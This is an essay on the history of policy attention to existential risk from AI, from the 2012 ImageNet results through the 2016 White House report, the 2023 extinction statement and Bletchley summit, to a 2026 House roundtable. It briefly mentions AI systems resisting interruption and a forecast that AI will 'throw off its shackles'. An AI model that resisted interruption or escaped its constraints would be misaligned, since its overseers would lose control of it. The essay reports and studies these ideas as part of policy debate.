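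Muehlhauser's post cited both cases as reasons for hope. Leaders had acted on asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, so they would probably take precautions against AI too if they could see it coming. He was not reassured, partly because he saw more than a 10 percent chance that there would be no visible signals. The slow response in both cases is another reason for doubt. Eighteen years passed between the Alvarez paper and NASA's goal, and 23 between the first official climate warning and Thatcher's speech. The delay over asteroids was fairly safe because a large impact in any given 18 years was extremely unlikely. If clear signals appeared only a few years before AI became dangerous, a response that slow would come too late.

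## How attention arrived after 2012 and what that shows

In the autumn of 2012, a neural network did surprisingly well in a contest for programs that identify objects in photographs. Within three years, Hawking, Musk and Gates had all warned about AI, but governments didn't treat the danger as a serious policy question until 2023. This order of events helps test the proposed causes of the earlier silence, because the main cause should have changed shortly before leaders joined the debate.

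### From a photograph contest to Bill Gates

Programs in the ImageNet challenge learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, then identified the objects in new ones, choosing among 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if all five were wrong. A University of Toronto team entered a deep neural network. The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the second-best entry. ImageNet (2012) released the full results on October 13.

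Most researchers in computer vision had assumed that people who understood the task in detail would have to design image-recognition systems by hand. Around the same time, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, because it used a neural network. The Toronto team trained its network in five or six days on two graphics cards, and expected faster chips and more data alone to improve the results. Joy had never explained how greater computing power would lead to intelligence. The contest provided part of an explanation, though naming objects in photographs is much easier than designing machines.

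| Date | Event | Years after the ImageNet results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | 1.5 |
| August 3, 2014 | Musk recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 1.8 |
| January 2–5, 2015 | Puerto Rico meeting | 2.2 |
| January 28, 2015 | Gates says he is concerned | 2.3 |
| October 12, 2016 | White House report | 4.0 |
| November 30, 2016 | Senate hearing | 4.1 |
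| May 30, 2023 | Statement on extinction | 10.6 |
| November 1–2, 2023 | British summit | 11.1 |

In their 2014 article in *The Independent*, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek introduced the subject with a new film about AI, *Transcendence*. As signs of rapid progress, they listed self-driving cars, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri. They did not mention the contest. Russell certainly followed the research, but the four chose examples that newspaper readers had heard of.

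They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all. They wrote that if aliens said they were coming in a few decades, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on. The warning was fuller than Hawking's few sentences in 2001, and a leading AI researcher had signed it. The advocates' new institutions may have helped, since Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge existential-risk center (University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

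Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which makes the advocates' case at book length, came out in Britain in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). The book's American release date was September 1 (East Idaho News, 2014, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*).

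On October 24, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. He also compared AI developers to a man with holy water who is sure he can control a demon, and the Washington Examiner used the comparison in its headline, *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). Few people as famous as Musk had asked governments to act on AI since Joy's essay.

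That December, Muehlhauser wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that comments by Musk and Hawking, along with Bostrom's book, had the media "buzzing". He tried to correct the impression that the advocates thought the danger was close. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but they wanted research to start early because they thought it would take decades. He suggested that the subject might have reached the stage climate science was at in 1975, when a few scientists had put together an initial case but there was no consensus.

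In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI developers and experts in economics, law and ethics. To encourage candor, it kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating what others said without permission, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). About 80 people attended, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies. They included Musk and all three founders of DeepMind, as a Less Wrong member reported in *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The closed meeting gave researchers who feared ridicule a safe place to discuss AI risk with respected colleagues.

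The Future of Life Institute also published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. The institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) lists coverage by the BBC, the *Financial Times* and more than a dozen other outlets, and announces Musk's donation for such research.

Gates joined in later that month in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He put himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). He expected machines to do many jobs first, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The week before, he had said he was not trying to stop AI or slow it down. Gates still thought the danger was decades away, so his willingness to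 speak may have changed more than his forecast.

### What governments did from 2016 to 2025

In 2016 the White House held four workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and invited written comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints many of the comments about long-term dangers. AAAI, the professional society whose 2009 panel had been reassuring, wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become conscious.

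Bostrom's institute offered four "shovel ready" research topics:

- keeping a system's behavior as intended when people can give it little feedback
- preventing a system from resisting when people interrupt it
- stopping a system from satisfying its goals in destructively literal ways
- working out what people want from their behavior, even when they behave irrationally

By the end of 2013, Bostrom and Muehlhauser had offered only broad research questions and outreach. An agency could fund these four topics.

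The White House report came out that October. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left humans "extinct at worst", but concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy" because the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on more capable systems. This was a cautious answer, but the National Research Council had not given Congress any answer in 2006.

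President Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He had talked to people such as Musk, and he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching. He thought that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, later generations could figure out what to do. This approach would work only if the signs appeared early enough.

Senator Ted Cruz chaired what his office called Congress's first hearing solely on AI that November. His opening statement, reprinted in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, covers medicine, driverless cars, economic growth and competition from China and Russia, but not the loss of human control. Eric Horvitz and a cofounder of OpenAI were among the five witnesses. According to Inverse, Senator Bill Nelson cited Musk's prediction that robots would take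 people's jobs, not his warnings about existential risk.

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 had little visible effect on what Congress discussed. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a count of how often AI came up in the Congressional Record. The total never exceeded nine in any year from 2011 through 2016, then rose every year to reach 129 in 2020. By then Congress was working on research funding, biased software, facial recognition, faked videos, jobs and foreign competition. American legislators took up AI several years before they took up existential risk from AI, so attention to the technology did not automatically bring attention to the danger.

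OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the heads of several leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had been on the Toronto team in 2012.

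Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

Attention then declined for a while. Safety was still prominent at the next year's meeting in Seoul, but by the Paris summit of February 2025 policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings approved of the change because it thought other harms from AI were more urgent.

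### The House roundtable of April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill people, but that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) also quotes Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who said he didn't have faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place.

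When Brad Sherman brought up superhuman intelligence at the 2003 hearing, the witnesses mostly estimated when it would arrive. In 2026, even a witness who doubted that AI would kill people asked for safety research.

The roundtable produced no law, and most of the discussion was about other things, such as federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic fakes and AI's energy consumption.

### Which causes changed before leaders did

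If leaders had mainly been deferring to experts, they should have changed their positions when the experts did. Governments roughly fit this pattern. In 2016 the White House adopted what it took to be the experts' consensus, and in 2023 officials reacted within months of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. Musk and Gates fit it less well, since they spoke out more than a year before AAAI told the White House that most researchers were skeptical. They must have needed only a book, their own view of the industry, or a few respected scientists such as Russell, who had begun speaking out in 2013.

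If fear of ridicule kept people quiet, a few speakers should quickly bring in others, even without news about the technology. This may have happened between May 2014 and January 2015, when Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke in turn and Gates mentioned Musk by name. But AI was also improving in those months, and we can't tell from the threshold model how much each man was reacting to the others. Governments could also act while the ridicule continued. In 2016 the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that doomsday scenarios belonged in "high-school debate clubs", and people in the White House press room were still laughing in 2023.

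No AI catastrophe preceded the 2023 summit, and politicians faced the same kind of elections as before. If weak incentives explained their earlier silence, they should have stayed quiet until a disaster happened or voters demanded action. Incentives do seem to explain which parts of the subject politicians prefer. Senators in 2016 talked about jobs, and House members in 2026 spent much of their roundtable on problems AI was already causing.

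Large donations came too late to have caused the warnings of 2014, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the main obstacle. Musk's large gift came eight months after the newspaper article, and Open Philanthropy's large grants began in 2016. However, smaller gifts had kept the early institutes running, and by 2023 the advocates had been receiving much larger funding for years.

Later events give mixed support to the explanation that advocates asked politicians for too little. In April 2013, a year before attention arrived, MIRI decided to do less public outreach, so its own efforts can't explain the change. Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico meeting were serious attempts to persuade influential people, but neither was aimed at legislators, who barely responded. When the White House asked for proposals in 2016, it received some and recommended research. Officials might have done as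 much earlier if somebody had given them a list of proposals.

Progress in AI came before both waves of attention. The ImageNet results preceded the 2014 article by a year and a half, and ChatGPT preceded the extinction statement by six months. Of the possible causes, this progress fits the timing best, but it also affected several of the others. It made some experts more worried, gave donors more to fund and let voters try AI for themselves. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that recent systems had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. The dates alone therefore can't separate ChatGPT's effect on ministers from that of Hinton's warning about it.

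### Why governments took longer

Nearly nine years passed between Musk's recommendation of Bostrom's book and the extinction statement. Musk could post a message as soon as he was convinced, but a government had to settle who was responsible and what to do, normally after consulting experts. In 2016 experts told American officials that general AI was decades away.

Waiting also seemed to do little harm. Obama could leave the problem to a later generation without rejecting the argument, and nobody could show that he was wrong. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the 2016 workshops emphasized short-term concerns more than general AI. After ChatGPT's release, ministers could try the technology themselves, many of their constituents were doing the same, and the heads of the companies building it had signed a warning about extinction. Officials no longer had to rely on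 philosophers and physicists to tell them the subject was worth their time.

### How the forecasts of 2013 turned out

In 2013 Muehlhauser asked whether leaders would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine", without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* includes an argument for hope whose basic structure came from Carl Shulman. Muehlhauser did not endorse it, and Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details:

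1. If visible signals come before advanced AI, leaders will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will come first.
3. If leaders take safety measures, they will handle AI well.

The evidence given for the second step was that performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly, and that new ideas often take years to refine. The reasons suggested for the third were that leaders could find the best experts through simple signs such as Nobel Prizes, and that early AI systems could help make later ones safe. But a conclusion can be doubtful even when each step is likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance of all three holding would be about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

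Visible signals did come, but leaders responded to them unevenly. The progress of 2012 to 2016 led to little beyond a report and a hearing, while ChatGPT led to a summit within a year. Nobel Prizes were a weaker guide than the argument assumed, since Wilczek already had one when he signed the 2014 article and governments did not react. One of Muehlhauser's main doubts was whether the safety measures would be good enough. In June 2013 he answered "probably not", and nobody yet knows whether he was right.

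*Elites and AI*, his collection of opinions from that month, includes three forecasts specific enough to compare with events. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that machines would soon match people at most tasks. Researchers would then move to more relevant work, and governments would worry more about safety. That describes 2023 well. He also thought that companies would have strong economic reasons to keep AI under control, and that each control problem would be only slightly harder than the last. We can't judge either of these claims from when leaders began paying attention.

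Wei Dai, a cryptographer, was gloomier. Even with steady progress on safety, he expected some AI eventually to "throw off its shackles", perhaps after a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites to slow AI down and study how to control it. He thought the scramble would probably come too late. The 2023 letter asking for a pause looks like part of such a scramble, and the laboratories did not pause, but we don't yet know whether it came too late.

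Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, was optimistic, partly because the world had avoided nuclear war and partly because a danger to everyone alive would motivate even people who didn't care about the distant future. He expected concern to spread among scientists and reach politicians through their advisers. This is roughly what happened in 2023, but in 2016 scientists' skepticism reached the White House the same way. Sinick also thought the most powerful people tended to be the most rational. Frost, speaking from inside Congress in 2026, was less confident in the institution.

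The collection also quotes the economist James Miller, who feared that the United States and China would race even if both understood the danger. If China went slowly, the United States could gain by going fast, and if China went fast, the United States would not want to fall behind. He thought companies had a similar problem, since an investor might bet on a reckless project because money would be worthless anyway if it destroyed the world. The economist Robin Hanson thought Miller's assumptions extreme. Anna Salamon of MIRI saw more room for cooperation, because nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. Events so far give both Miller and Salamon some support. Company heads signed a warning about extinction from AI and kept building it, while the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration.

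### Whether donors and companies manufactured the attention

Some critics think AI companies promote talk of extinction because it serves them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI executives draw attention to possible future disasters instead. He argues that this makes discrimination and faked videos seem minor and the companies seem like the only ones who can control the technology. He notes that von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in 2023 and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules the companies had designed.

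Bareis and colleagues argue that influential figures such as Musk, Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have helped spread alarming claims that bring attention, political power and investment.

The dates rule out the strongest form of this view, that AI companies invented the argument about AI risk to protect their business. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Joy, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were all writing about AI risk by 2002. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The donors who paid for much of the later work mostly took up an argument that others had already made.

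Industry did not always find the argument useful, either. The Chamber of Commerce dismissed it in 2016. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped draft. It would have required safety measures against catastrophic harm and made companies liable for failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The three companies' opposition suggests that talk of catastrophe did not mainly protect large companies from regulation.

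Kayser-Bril also says that American government documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The White House's 2016 report did mention extinction, but it gave the possibility so little weight that his larger point about officials' priorities still holds.

The critics have a better case about 2023. Donors had funded the organizations behind both public statements, and executives who signed could hope for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause and founded an AI company the same year. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked and repeated it than followed a secret plan. This seems plausible for some of them, and it would explain why the warning became more prominent, but it wouldn't show whether the warning is true. Climate campaigns also have rich donors, and some companies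 profit from climate policy, but neither fact settles whether climate warnings are correct.

Bareis and colleagues think that speculation about existential risk from AI hinders the regulation of present harms, but their review was not designed to measure this. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that dangerous machines would be conscious, and few discussed the companies and infrastructure that any such machine would need. These are serious weaknesses in the literature, although the advocates' main argument does not depend on consciousness.

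In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments in which they showed a total of 10,800 people different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

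This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee has a limited number of hearing days and an official who spends a month on a safety summit cannot spend that month on discrimination. Nobody seems to have measured that trade-off directly, though members at the House roundtable in April 2026 discussed pornographic fakes, government data and the possible destruction of humanity in one session.
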